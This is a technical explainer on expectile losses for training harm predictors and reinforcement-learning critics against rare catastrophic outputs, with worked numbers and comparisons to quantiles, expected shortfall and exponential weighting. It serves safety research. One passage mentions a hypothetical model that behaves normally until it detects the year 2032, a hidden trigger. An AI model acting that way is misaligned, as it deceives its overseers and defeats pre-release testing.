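# Asymmetric expectile losses for training models against rare catastrophic outputs

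## Expectiles and the problem of rare catastrophic outputs

An expectile loss scores a prediction by its squared distance from the truth, but weights errors in one direction more heavily. When the quantity to predict is harm, the loss penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate of the same size. The expectile is the prediction that minimizes the average of this loss. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers in reinforcement learning and safe control adopted it later, partly because it needs only a small change to the code that trains a neural network. It is appealing for AI safety because standard training improves an average, which can look excellent even when a model occasionally does something terrible.

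### What training does with a loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function compares the network's prediction with the right answer and returns a number that is larger for worse predictions. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average of that number over many examples.

The usual method is gradient descent. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the average loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

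The networks discussed below serve as policies or value functions. A policy chooses actions or generates text. Given a situation or a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. A value function, or critic, predicts the total future reward or harm that will follow from a situation. In a chess program, the policy proposes moves and the value function estimates how the game will turn out from a given position. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own actions, often uses both.

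Much of that field scores outcomes by reward, where higher is better. A harm score reverses the sign, so higher is worse and a reward of −10 becomes a harm of 10.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a network predicts the harm score of a language model's outputs. One output in 10,000 has a harm score of 1, and all the others have scores close to 0. If the network predicts 0 for the bad output, the squared error is 1, which adds 0.0001 to the average loss. If it is typically off by 0.05 on the ordinary outputs, those errors add 0.0025, or 25 times as much. Reducing that typical error from 0.05 to 0.049 lowers the average loss by about as much as predicting the bad output perfectly.

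Over a million uses, though, that output turns up about 100 times, and over a billion uses about 100,000 times.

Raising the harm score from 1 to 1,000 would change the first calculation, because the missed output would then dominate the average if it appeared in the training data. But a random sample of 5,000 outputs has a 61% chance of not including it, in which case it contributes nothing to the loss, whatever its weight.

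Language models can give harmful answers too rarely for a test with one answer per request to reveal them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks (special wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). With one answer per request, produced by choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on single answers but reached only 63.9% with repeated sampling.

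An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so the exact percentages are reliable only if its false-alarm rate was very low. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one hit on about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless.

The same paper works out what small probabilities mean at scale: with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, a model produces one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%, since some days bring several and others none.)

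That study sets a fairly low bar for "harmful" outputs. One test request is for instructions on writing a deceptive email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 post from a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, sets a much higher bar for "catastrophic" behaviour, which it defines as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though undesirable, would not. The post's running example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

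A loss function has to assign numbers to outputs rather than simply prohibit some of them, so for training, catastrophic outputs have to be defined by degree. An output is catastrophic if its harm is so large that even a very small probability of it matters. The base rate, p, is the probability that an output is catastrophic under the given distribution of inputs and outputs.

Adversarial training before release can miss rare catastrophic failures. In this method, a red team searches for inputs that produce catastrophic behaviour, and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do so. The Alignment Research Center objects that users will try inputs the red team never considered, and that some users will search harder than the red team did. A model also usually spends far more time in deployment than in training. A failure with probability one in ten million per use has about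 a 90% chance of never appearing in a million training samples, but would occur about 100 times in a billion uses.

Rare failures can also become much more likely when the inputs change, as Hilton (2025) stresses in *Low probability estimation*. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Even a carefully measured base rate from before release therefore applies only to the inputs of that time.

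The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of catastrophe from a network's internal structure, without having to find a catastrophic input. Its researchers ran into the averaging problem there too. They were fitting a statistical model to a network's internal activity by minimising an average measure of mismatch, and they noted that the fitting process might never pick up a feature tracking "lethality", because such a feature could be almost useless for describing typical inputs even though it was very informative about catastrophe. They wanted a loss more sensitive to the differences that affect catastrophe, and listed its exact form as a major open question. An expectile loss addresses the same weakness by changing how much each error counts, but it does not answer their question, which concerns whole distributions of activity rather than predictions of harm.

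### The loss and the balance condition

Let x be the true harm, m the prediction, and u = x − m the error. A positive u means that the prediction was too low. The expectile loss is

L(u) = |τ − 1{u is negative}| · u²

The term 1{u is negative} equals 1 when u is below zero and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore τ·u² when the prediction is too low and (1 − τ)·u² when it is too high. The asymmetry parameter τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal, and the loss is ordinary squared error up to a constant factor.

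The weight ratio, τ/(1 − τ), determines how much more heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate than an overestimate of the same size. At τ = 0.9, the ratio is 9. One can also choose the two weights first and calculate τ from them. *Reframing Video Inverse Tone Mapping as Blind Posterior Inference* (2026), which applies the loss to reconstructing brightness in video, sets separate weights for underestimates and overestimates and divides the first by their sum to get τ, so weights of 9 and 1 give τ = 0.9.

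To find the best single prediction, write the average loss as a function of m, with E standing for the average over all cases:

A(m) = τ · E[max(0, x − m)²] + (1 − τ) · E[max(0, m − x)²]

The first term collects the underestimates and the second the overestimates. Differentiating with respect to m gives

A′(m) = −2τ · E[max(0, x − m)] + 2(1 − τ) · E[max(0, m − x)]

At the minimum this derivative is zero, so

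τ · E[max(0, x − m)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(0, m − x)]

In words, τ times the average underestimate equals (1 − τ) times the average overestimate. Both averages are taken over all cases, and a case with an error on the other side counts as zero. The balance depends on the sizes of the errors rather than their squares.

Raising m shrinks the left side and enlarges the right, so the two are equal at only one value of m. *Circular Expectiles* (2026) gives the general result that exactly one minimiser exists whenever the quantity has a finite mean. This covers harms with tails so heavy that their mean square is infinite, although the loss then needs a small correction before one can average it. Cho, in *Expectile regression*, works in the opposite direction, from the balance condition in a software library's documentation to the loss.

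A useful predictor's answer depends on the situation s, so in practice a function m(s) replaces the single number m. Minimising the same average loss then yields the expectile of harm for each situation. *V-OCBF* (2025), a paper on learning safety filters for control systems from recorded data, describes this version and notes that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can fit it.

### Five numbers worked by hand

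Take five outputs with harms 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. The prediction m will lie between 0 and 10, so it overestimates four of them by m and underestimates the last by 10 − m. Both averages in the balance condition divide by five, which cancels, leaving

τ · (10 − m) = (1 − τ) · 4m

At τ = 0.5 this becomes 10 − m = 4m, so m = 2, the ordinary mean. At τ = 0.9 it becomes 9 − 0.9m = 0.4m, so m = 9/1.3, or about 6.92. With that value, the two sides of the balance, 0.9 × 3.08 and 0.1 × 4 × 6.92, both equal about 2.77.

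*Interpreting Expectiles* (Philipps, 2022) describes an expectile more intuitively, as the value that would be the mean if the values above it were more likely than they are. With a weight ratio of 9, the 10 counts nine times and each of the four 0s counts once, so the mean is 90/13, again 6.92.

Gradient descent starting from the mean also converges to 6.92. With τ = 0.9, the derivative at the mean, m = 2, is −2 × (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 × 2)/5 = −2.56. With a learning rate of 0.5, the next prediction is 2 + 1.28 = 3.28, and the one after that is 4.23. Each step closes 26% of the remaining gap to 6.92.

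A quantile is the value that a given fraction of outcomes falls below. It depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the last of the five harms rises from 10 to 10,000, the 0.7 quantile stays at 0, while the 0.7 expectile rises from 3.7 to 3,684. Because expectiles depend on these distances, τ is not a percentile. Schulze Waltrup, Sobotka and colleagues (2015), in *Expectile and quantile regression*, calculate that the 1% quantile of a standard normal distribution is its expectile at about τ = 0.00145. By symmetry, the 99% quantile is the expectile at about τ = 0.9985.

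One harm in five is not rare. When only one output in 10,000 scores 10, τ = 0.9 moves the prediction only from 0.001 to 0.009, so rare harms need a τ much closer to 1.

### From production frontiers to neural networks

The idea first appeared in a study of factories and farms. Aigner, Amemiya and Poirier (1976), in *On the Estimation of Production Frontiers*, wanted to estimate the most that a firm could produce from given inputs, rather than what a typical firm produces. A firm can fall short of this frontier through inefficiency, while measurement error can push its recorded output either way. According to Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, the earlier paper let positive and negative errors have different spreads, with one parameter between 0 and 1 controlling the balance. A value of one half gave the average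 production function, and a value of 1 gave the full frontier. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues also credit the 1976 paper with the argument that matters most for safety, which is that errors with unequal consequences can be given unequal weights.

The standard reference, Powell and Newey's *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (1987), came eleven years later and used the loss to fit linear regression models. They presented the results as analogous to quantile regression but much simpler to calculate. Their main application was checking assumptions, such as whether the errors in a regression have the same spread everywhere. For a long time, few others took up the method. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues counted about 100 citations of the 1987 paper in November 2013, against about 1,850 for the founding paper on quantile regression. They attributed the gap to quantiles being easier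 to interpret.

Expectiles have a practical advantage over quantiles for training neural networks. The standard quantile loss has a kink at zero error, and its gradient is the same size for huge and tiny errors on the same side. The expectile loss is smooth, and its gradient is the squared-error gradient multiplied by a weight. *Reframing Video Inverse Tone Mapping as Blind Posterior Inference* implements the switch to the expectile loss in two lines of code.

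An early network of this kind came from finance. *Nonparametric Conditional Autoregressive Expectile model via Neural Network* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2015) used a small network to predict the risk of large losses on six stock indices from the size of the previous day's return and the network's own previous prediction. The researchers said that earlier networks in this line of work had estimated only quantiles, and they found their results competitive with established risk models. Two of them also worked on another expectile network, described in *Expectile regression neural network model with applications* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2017).

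*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) later applied expectiles to deep reinforcement learning. Its agent, ER-DQN, learned several expectiles of the future score in each situation instead of just the mean. Across 57 Atari games, a version with 11 expectiles achieved a substantially higher mean score, relative to human players, than an established agent that learned 200 quantiles. It also beat a simpler version with 201 expectiles that skipped the step of reconstructing a plausible set of outcomes from the expectiles before each update, so changing the loss was not enough by itself. The paper measured success by average game score, so its results don't show how well the agent predicted rare disasters.

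A later application in genetics gives some idea of how much asymmetry increases ordinary prediction error. In *Expectile Neural Networks for Genetic Data Analysis of Complex Diseases*, Lin, Tong and colleagues (2020) used genetic data to predict the largest number of cigarettes that people had smoked in a day. They measured each network's squared error on people it had not seen in training. The error was 503 at τ = 0.5 and 810 at τ = 0.9. A linear expectile model had an error of 883 at τ = 0.9. The definition of an expectile implies some increase at the higher τ, because a prediction deliberately placed above the mean is a poorer guess at the typical case.

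## Deciding where in the system to apply the loss

An expectile summarises a spread of possible harms, and its meaning depends on where the spread comes from. The spread can come from chance, because the same action can end well or badly, or from choice, because different actions lead to different results. A cautious developer wants a critic that gives extra weight to bad luck. A system can avoid bad choices, though, and several successful methods use expectiles to estimate what the best available choice would achieve, which means giving the extra weight to good results instead. A developer who confuses chance with choice can train a system to gamble.

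### Three places for the loss

The most direct place to apply the loss is a separate predictor of harm, which a developer might use to block a language model's outputs or send them to a reviewer. The uncertainty about harm depends on the predictor's input. A predictor that receives only the prompt has to account for every output the language model might produce. Including the finished output in the input reduces the uncertainty, though raters may still disagree about the output and nobody knows what its reader will do next. The expectile summarises the distribution of harm given the input, and τ has to be above 0.5 so that the loss penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

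Suppose that, for some prompt, one output in 100 has a harm score of 100 and the rest score 0. The mean is 1, but at τ = 0.99 the expectile is 50, because the weight ratio of 99 cancels the 99-to-1 odds against the bad output. If the input fully determines the harm, there is no spread, so the expectile equals the true harm for any τ.

The second place to apply the loss is the value function in reinforcement learning. A critic predicts total future harm, which depends on how the environment responds and on which actions the policy (or, in recorded data, whoever was in control) takes. The developer has to decide which of these two sources of variation the expectile covers. The high-harm side needs the heavier weight if the expectile covers the environment's response, but the low-harm side needs it if the expectile covers the choice of action and the aim is to find the best one.

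An expectile can also be the policy's objective, as in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026). The expectile then summarises the harm of everything the policy might do, including variation from its random sampling. The high-harm side again needs the heavier weight.

Scoring by reward instead of harm reverses the asymmetry of the loss. The τ-expectile of harm is minus the (1 − τ)-expectile of the corresponding reward, so a level of 0.2 on rewards is equivalent to τ = 0.8 on harm.

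### A yes-or-no label or a graded score

Harm scores can be yes-or-no labels, with 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, or they can be graded numbers. With labels, the expectile loss does surprisingly little. If a catastrophe has probability p, the balance condition becomes

τ · p · (1 − m) = (1 − τ) · (1 − p) · m

Writing w for the weight ratio and rearranging gives

m/(1 − m) = w · p/(1 − p)

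The expectile multiplies the odds of catastrophe by w. At τ = 0.9, a probability of one in 10,000 becomes about nine in 10,000. Every situation's odds rise by the same factor, so the ranking of situations by risk stays the same. A developer with an accurate estimate of the probability could make the same decisions by lowering the alarm threshold.

With graded harm scores, the expectile can rank situations differently from the mean. Suppose one situation has a 10% chance of harm 10 and otherwise none, while another has a certain harm of 1.5. The second is worse by the mean, at 1.5 against 1, but the first is worse by the expectile at τ = 0.9, at 5 against 1.5.

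Grading also lets a network learn from near misses. In some tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems, a robot must keep below a speed limit. The standard cost is 1 when the robot exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. *V-OCBF* replaces this with the gap between the limit and the current speed. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with a limit of 0.7402, a speed of 0.73 then scores much worse than standing still, although the standard cost is 0 for both.

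A graded score requires someone to set the scale, and that choice matters because an expectile, unlike a quantile, depends on the size of the worst harms. Unlike speed, harm in text has no natural unit, so two groups of raters could produce quite different predictors from the same outputs. A graded score is still the better choice if raters can roughly agree on how much worse one harm is than another. If they can't, an ordinary probability estimate with a low alarm threshold is simpler, and an expectile fitted to binary labels would in principle add nothing.

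### Making a critic pessimistic about chance

Critics usually learn by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one prediction contains another prediction. In terms of harm, the standard rule, known as the Bellman equation, is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the predicted total harm after action a in situation s, c is the immediate harm, and V(s′) is the predicted harm from the next situation, s′. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant harm count for less. Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average over next situations with an expectile:

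Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · Expectile_τ[V(s′)]

The method, called ExpectRL, changes only the critic's loss in the code. For each recorded step, the program adds the immediate harm to the discounted prediction for the situation that followed, and compares this target with the critic's current prediction. At τ = 0.8, the squared error counts four times as much when the prediction was too low as when it was too high. The program does not need the probabilities of the possible next situations, because those situations appear in the data in roughly the right proportions.

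The order of subtraction in the loss matters. Clavier and colleagues work with rewards, so they use levels below 0.5, and they define the loss on the target minus the prediction. However, their formula for training the critic uses the prediction minus the target. Anyone who copied it literally, with a level of 0.2, would get an optimistic critic instead of a pessimistic one.

ExpectRL is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can change the environment's probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a harm of 10 with probability 0.1 and to no harm otherwise. The mean harm is 1. At τ = 0.8 the expectile is 3.08, which would be the mean if the bad outcome had probability 0.308. In effect, the opponent has multiplied the probability of the bad outcome by 3.08 and that of the good outcome by 0.77. The first factor is four times the second, which matches the weight ratio w. Clavier and colleagues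 show that, in general, the opponent may rescale the probabilities in any way that keeps the largest factor within w times the smallest. The critic learns the policy's value in the worst environment this allows.

The opponent can interfere at every step, so the pessimism compounds. If the harm of 10 requires three such 10% events in a row, its true probability is 0.001. Without discounting, the critic values the first step as though that probability were about 0.029. A single expectile of the total harm at τ = 0.8 would treat it as about 0.004. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, call the step-by-step version dynamic risk and the single expectile static risk. Dynamic risk may suit catastrophes that need a chain of unlikely failures, but it makes the critic's output harder to interpret.

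The opponent also cannot raise a probability of zero, because it only multiplies existing probabilities. If a rare harm cannot occur in the training environment, the critic gives it no weight at any τ.

Clavier and colleagues tested ExpectRL on simulated robots. Their baseline, TD3, is a standard algorithm that trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions to counteract a tendency to overestimate rewards. ExpectRL trained only one critic, using the best of four values of τ for each task (0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on the harm scale). Over ten training runs, it averaged 4,460 on the Ant task, against 3,650 for TD3 and 1,900 for TD3 with a single critic. It beat TD3 on four of the five tasks and lost on HalfCheetah, by 10,420 to 10,910. Because the simulated physics is essentially deterministic, the gains probably came from correcting the critic's errors rather than from giving more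 weight to unlucky outcomes.

A second set of experiments was more relevant to safety. The researchers trained robots in one environment, then tested them in 10, 100 or 1,000 variants of it, depending on how many properties, such as friction and body mass, they changed. ExpectRL's score on the worst variant was higher than TD3's in all 15 tests. When friction varied for the Walker robot, TD3 scored 680 and ExpectRL scored 2,770. In the equivalent test for Hopper, the scores were 400 and 440, and several of the other differences were small compared with the reported uncertainty. ExpectRL did less well against M2TD3, a leading method designed for robustness, winning only nine of the 15 worst-variant comparisons even when ExpectRL was trained on randomly varied environments.

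"Worst" here means the variant with the lowest average over 30 runs. One disastrous run among 29 good ones might not noticeably lower that average, so the results are better evidence that ExpectRL protects against changed conditions than that it protects against rare disasters.

For language models there is a further problem. ExpectRL's expectile covers the environment's response but averages over the policy's own random choices. Luo and Delage describe both options and also choose to average, partly because treating the policy's randomness as a risk could discourage exploration. But when a language model writes a reply, the next situation is simply the text so far plus the word it has just chosen. The environment adds no randomness. What makes one answer in 10,000 harmful is the random sampling of words, and a critic that averages over the sampling would learn the ordinary mean at any τ.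 To make it pessimistic about its own rare outputs, the developer would have to include the policy's choices in the expectile. (Models that use tools or converse with people do face some outside randomness, which ExpectRL's version would cover.)

### Using an expectile to find the best action

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) uses the same loss for almost the opposite purpose. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. Ordinary Q-learning values a situation by its best action, and finding that action requires using the critic to score actions that are absent from the data. The critic's predictions for those actions are often wrong, and picking the highest prediction favours actions whose value it overestimates.

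Their method, implicit Q-learning, avoids the search. The data contain different actions taken in similar situations, so the values vary with the action, which is the random quantity here. A high expectile of these values, measured as reward, approximates the value of the best recorded action and converges to it as τ approaches 1. On a harm scale the corresponding τ is low, so the levels they used, 0.7 and 0.9, become 0.3 and 0.1.

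Implicit Q-learning did well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks. In the six Ant Maze tasks, a four-legged robot must get through a maze, often by combining pieces of routes that never reached the goal. The method scored 378.0 in total, against 303.6 for the best earlier method. On nine locomotion tasks it scored 692.4, slightly below that earlier method's 698.5. Kostrikov and colleagues found high expectile levels crucial on the mazes, but note that a higher level makes the optimisation harder. All of these scores measure reward, so they don't measure rare harm.

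### Finding the lowest violation that any action allows

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to safety. Its method, FISOR, uses recorded data to estimate whether any policy could keep a system within its constraints. A violation score, h, is positive when the system breaks a constraint and zero or negative otherwise. V_h(s) is the smallest maximum future value of h that any policy can achieve starting from state s. If V_h(s) is zero or below, at least one policy can avoid violations from s onward.

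FISOR learns this value with two losses. For each recorded step, it computes the target

(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

With γ close to 1, this is roughly the larger of the present violation and the worst one still to come. The paper fits Q_h(s, a), the action's violation value, to these targets with ordinary squared error. It then fits V_h(s) to the values of the recorded actions with a reversed expectile loss, which weights the low values more heavily. It sets that loss's level at 0.9, which is τ = 0.1 on a harm scale.

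The policy favours high-reward actions with Q_h at or below zero when a safe course of action exists. When none exists, it favours actions that should reduce the violation. As a further precaution, the program samples 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest Q_h.

Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with six other methods on 26 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline learning that includes simulated robots and cars. They divided each method's average cost by the allowed limit, so a result below 1 passed. Only FISOR passed every task. Its average normalised costs on the three groups of tasks were 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25, compared with 4.31, 2.09 and 1.45 for the Constrained Decision Transformer, a well-known competitor. FISOR earned less reward than the Constrained Decision Transformer on the first two groups, scoring 0.30 and 0.39 against 0.50 and 0.63.

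A method could pass and still commit violations. FISOR's highest normalised cost was 0.89, on the CarPush2 task. The limit there was 10, so FISOR incurred about nine units of cost per episode. Each result also came from only 60 episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, which is far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000.

The reversed loss was only one part of FISOR's design. Removing its special rule for situations that have no safe way forward raised normalised cost on one driving task, CarButton1, from 0.26 to 4.61. In another test, Zheng and colleagues replaced the signed violation value with a cumulative cost, which can never fall below zero. Reward on the CarRun task fell from 0.73 to −0.33, and normalised cost on DroneRun rose from 0.55 to 5.12. They argue that a network can rarely output exactly zero, so small errors made far too many situations appear unsafe.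 This result favours signed, graded scores over costs that stop at zero, although the test also replaced the worst violation with a sum.

*V-OCBF* uses a similar value to train a safety filter, which leaves a controller's actions alone when they are safe and otherwise changes them as little as possible. Its scale is reversed, with larger values meaning safer, so a high expectile level again favours the best recorded results. In the first test, a simulated vehicle had to steer around an obstacle, and the training data came from 1,500 runs of random steering. With the filter, 98.28% of test episodes were safe, compared with 95.78% for FISOR and 48.92% for a controller that imitated the data. In a second test, a boat had to avoid obstacles in a current, and 97.56% of episodes were safe with the filter, compared with 85.78% for FISOR. Both tests used 500 episodes and five random seeds.

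Most of the improvement over imitation came from having a filter at all. With the expectile level at 0.5, where the loss is ordinary squared error, 96.53% of the vehicle episodes were safe. Raising the level to 0.99 increased this to 98.28%, halving the unsafe share from 3.47% to 1.72%.

Because the four papers measure different things, their published levels are easy to misread:

| Source | Score used | Published level | τ on a harm scale | The expectile leans towards |
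|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clavier and colleagues | Reward | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 0.6 | Bad luck |
| Kostrikov and colleagues | Reward | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.1 | The best recorded action |
| Zheng and colleagues | Violation, with the loss reversed | 0.9 | 0.1 | The action with the lowest violation |
| *V-OCBF* | Safety | 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.1 and 0.01 | The safest recorded result |

### Mistaking good luck for a good choice

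*V-OCBF* trains its filter with a single loss, whose targets depend on both the recorded action and what happened next. In a random environment, a loss that favors the best action therefore also favors lucky outcomes. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because each action has only one result.

Suppose a system has two actions. The safe one always causes a harm of 2. The gamble causes no harm 99% of the time and a harm of 1,000 the other 1%, so its mean harm is 10. The value of each action depends on the τ that the critic applies to its outcomes:

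| τ applied to outcomes | Safe action | Gamble | Action with the lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.12 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | Safe action |
| 0.9 | 2 | 83.3 | Safe action |

At τ = 0.1, the gamble's value m satisfies 0.1 × 0.01 × (1,000 − m) = 0.9 × 0.99 × m, which gives m = 1.12. The critic would rank the gamble above the alternative, even though the gamble has five times the average harm and a 1% chance of catastrophe. A stronger asymmetry makes this worse, with the gamble's value falling to about 0.10 at τ = 0.01.

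Kostrikov and colleagues considered a single loss of this kind but rejected it, because a high target might reflect only a "lucky" sample. They instead learned two functions. The first, Q, uses ordinary squared error and averages over chance, so it gives the two actions harms of 2 and 10. The second, V, applies the expectile only to differences between actions. If both actions are equally common in the data, τ = 0.1 gives V = 2.8, close to the safe action's harm of 2. The gamble's lucky outcomes no longer bias the critic, because Q has already averaged them with the bad ones.

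This removes the bias toward lucky outcomes but adds no aversion to rare harm. FISOR uses the same split and has the same limitation in a random environment. For example, an action might leave a system 1 unit inside its limit 99% of the time and 10 units outside it the other 1%. The average violation is −0.89, so FISOR would class the action as safe.

A developer could correct this by using two expectiles, with a high τ when fitting Q to account for chance in the outcomes and a low τ when fitting V to account for the choice of action. The τ for Q would need to be very high. In this example, τ = 0.9 gives a violation of −0.08, just inside the limit, while τ = 0.99 gives 4.5, outside it.

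*V-OCBF* reports signs of the problem in its own single-loss method, which it tested on three robot tasks whose data were not strictly deterministic. Raising the expectile level from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the average cost for Hopper from 0 to 0.27 and reduced its reward from 770 to 527. Costs also rose from 0 for Half Cheetah and Ant, but only to 0.05 and 0.02. The paper attributes this to chance events that made some results look better than they should. It recommends 0.9, although its headline vehicle result matches the one it lists for 0.99.

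Other recent methods face the same difficulty. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded data to estimate the best combination of reward and cost that a policy could achieve. It uses an expectile instead of a strict maximum, which rare lucky transitions would inflate. The expectile reduces this inflation, but the recorded totals still depend on both the actions chosen and luck. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) applies an expectile to rewards collected over several steps, to compensate for poor decisions by older versions of the policy. Panahi and colleagues prove that their procedure reaches the best policy when the environment is deterministic.

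Even then, the critic's errors create some spread. In *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms*, Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues (2024) studied ways of making a critic assume better actions than the policy currently takes, including using an upper expectile of reward. They note that favouring the actions that look best too strongly can destabilise learning by overestimating their value. Similarly, when the critic estimates harm, a low τ favours actions whose harm it has underestimated, even if the effects of action choice are separated from those of chance.

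## Choosing between expectiles, quantiles, expected shortfall and exponential weighting

An expectile summarises a distribution of harm as a single number, giving extra weight to the worse outcomes. Quantiles, expected shortfall and exponential weighting serve a similar purpose, and most studies of rare bad outputs from language models have used one of these instead. The four differ in how much they change when the worst outcome gets worse, and in how easily a network can learn them from examples.

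### Four numbers for one distribution

If a system's outputs have harm 0 with probability 0.99, harm 1 with probability 0.009 and harm 100 with probability 0.001, the mean harm is 0.109.

The quantile at level α is the smallest number m such that harm is at most m with probability at least α. At α = 0.995 it is 1, because 99% of outputs score 0 and 99.9% score 1 or less.

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average of the worst 1 − α of outcomes. If q(u) is the quantile at level u, then

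ES = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ q(u) du, with u running from α to 1

At α = 0.995, the worst 0.5% of outputs is five in every 1,000, one with harm 100 and four with harm 1. The expected shortfall is their average harm, (0.001 × 100 + 0.004 × 1)/0.005 = 20.8.

For the expectile at τ = 0.995, the weight ratio is 199, and the balance condition is

199 × 0.001 × (100 − m) = 0.99 × m + 0.009 × (m − 1)

which gives m = 16.6.

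Exponential weighting uses the formula

R = (1/t) · log E[exp(t · x)]

A positive t gives large harms extra weight. R approaches the mean as t approaches zero, and the largest possible harm as t grows. At t = 0.08, the average of exp(0.08x) is 3.98, its logarithm is 1.38, and R is 17.3. Finance researchers call R the entropic risk measure. *Tilted empirical risk minimization* (Li, 2021) describes its use in machine learning, where x is the training loss on each example and the program minimises R instead of the average loss.

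Now let the worst harm rise from 100 to 1,000, with its probability unchanged:

| Objective | Setting | Worst harm 100 | Worst harm 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | 0.109 | 1.009 |
| Quantile | α = 0.995 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall | α = 0.995 | 20.8 | 200.8 |
| Expectile | τ = 0.995 | 16.6 | 166.1 |
| Exponential weighting | t = 0.08 | 17.3 | 913.7 |

The quantile does not change. At a level of 0.9995 it would equal the worst harm in both cases, but it would then be unaffected by harms rarer than one in 2,000. The expectile and the expected shortfall both rise about tenfold. Exponential weighting rises 53-fold, close to the maximum, so a value of t that suits harms of up to 100 gives nearly the worst-case value when the largest harm is 1,000.

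### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner and three colleagues proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. A measure that meets all four is coherent. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, state the conditions for losses, which carry over directly to harm:

- Monotonicity: if one harm is never smaller than another, its number is not smaller either.
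- Translation invariance: adding a fixed harm to every outcome adds the same amount to the number.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every harm by a positive constant multiplies the number by that constant.
- Subadditivity: the number for two harms added together is no larger than the sum of their separate numbers.

Expected shortfall is coherent, and so are expectiles with τ of at least 0.5. Exponential weighting fails positive homogeneity (see the table), so a team that switched from measuring harm in dollars to cents would have to divide t by 100 to keep the same attitude to risk.

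Quantiles are not subadditive, meaning that the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose an AI agent uses two tools that fail independently, each causing a harm of 100 with probability 0.004. The 0.995 quantile of harm is 0 for each tool, but the chance that at least one fails is about 0.8%, so the 0.995 quantile of their total harm is 100. A developer who checked each tool's quantile separately would miss this risk. At τ = 0.995, the expectile is 44.4 for each tool and 61.7 for the total, so the sum of the separate expectiles, 88.8, is an upper bound on the expectile of the total.

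That is the main practical benefit of coherence for AI systems with many parts. It matters less for a filter that scores one output at a time and never adds the scores.

### Elicitability

A number is elicitable if predicting it minimises the average of some loss. Squared error elicits the mean, the expectile loss elicits the expectile, and quantiles are elicitable too. *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives a loss that elicits exponential weighting, m + (exp(t(x − m)) − 1)/t.

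A statistic is elicitable if its true value minimises the expected value of some loss function. A neural network can learn such a statistic by gradient descent on that loss alone, and the same loss ranks competing networks fairly on new data. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, warns that scoring predictions with an unsuitable loss can be badly misleading, and cites a simulation in which skilful forecasts ranked below an uninformed forecast of no change.

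Expected shortfall is not elicitable, meaning that no loss function exists whose average is always minimised by predicting it. If a prediction minimises the average loss for each of two systems, it also minimises the average loss when a coin toss decides which system runs, because the new average is the mean of the other two. An elicitable number that is equal for two systems therefore keeps the same value for any random mixture of them. Suppose one system always causes a harm of 10, and another causes a harm of 20 in 5% of cases and none otherwise. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, each has an expected shortfall of 10. If a coin toss decides which system runs, the worst 10% contains harm 20 with probability 0.025 and harm 10 with probability 0.075, so the expected shortfall of the mixture is 12.5.

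The expectile at τ = 0.95 is 10 for both systems and for the mixture. *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019) calls this property invariance under randomisation.

### Why only expectiles have both properties

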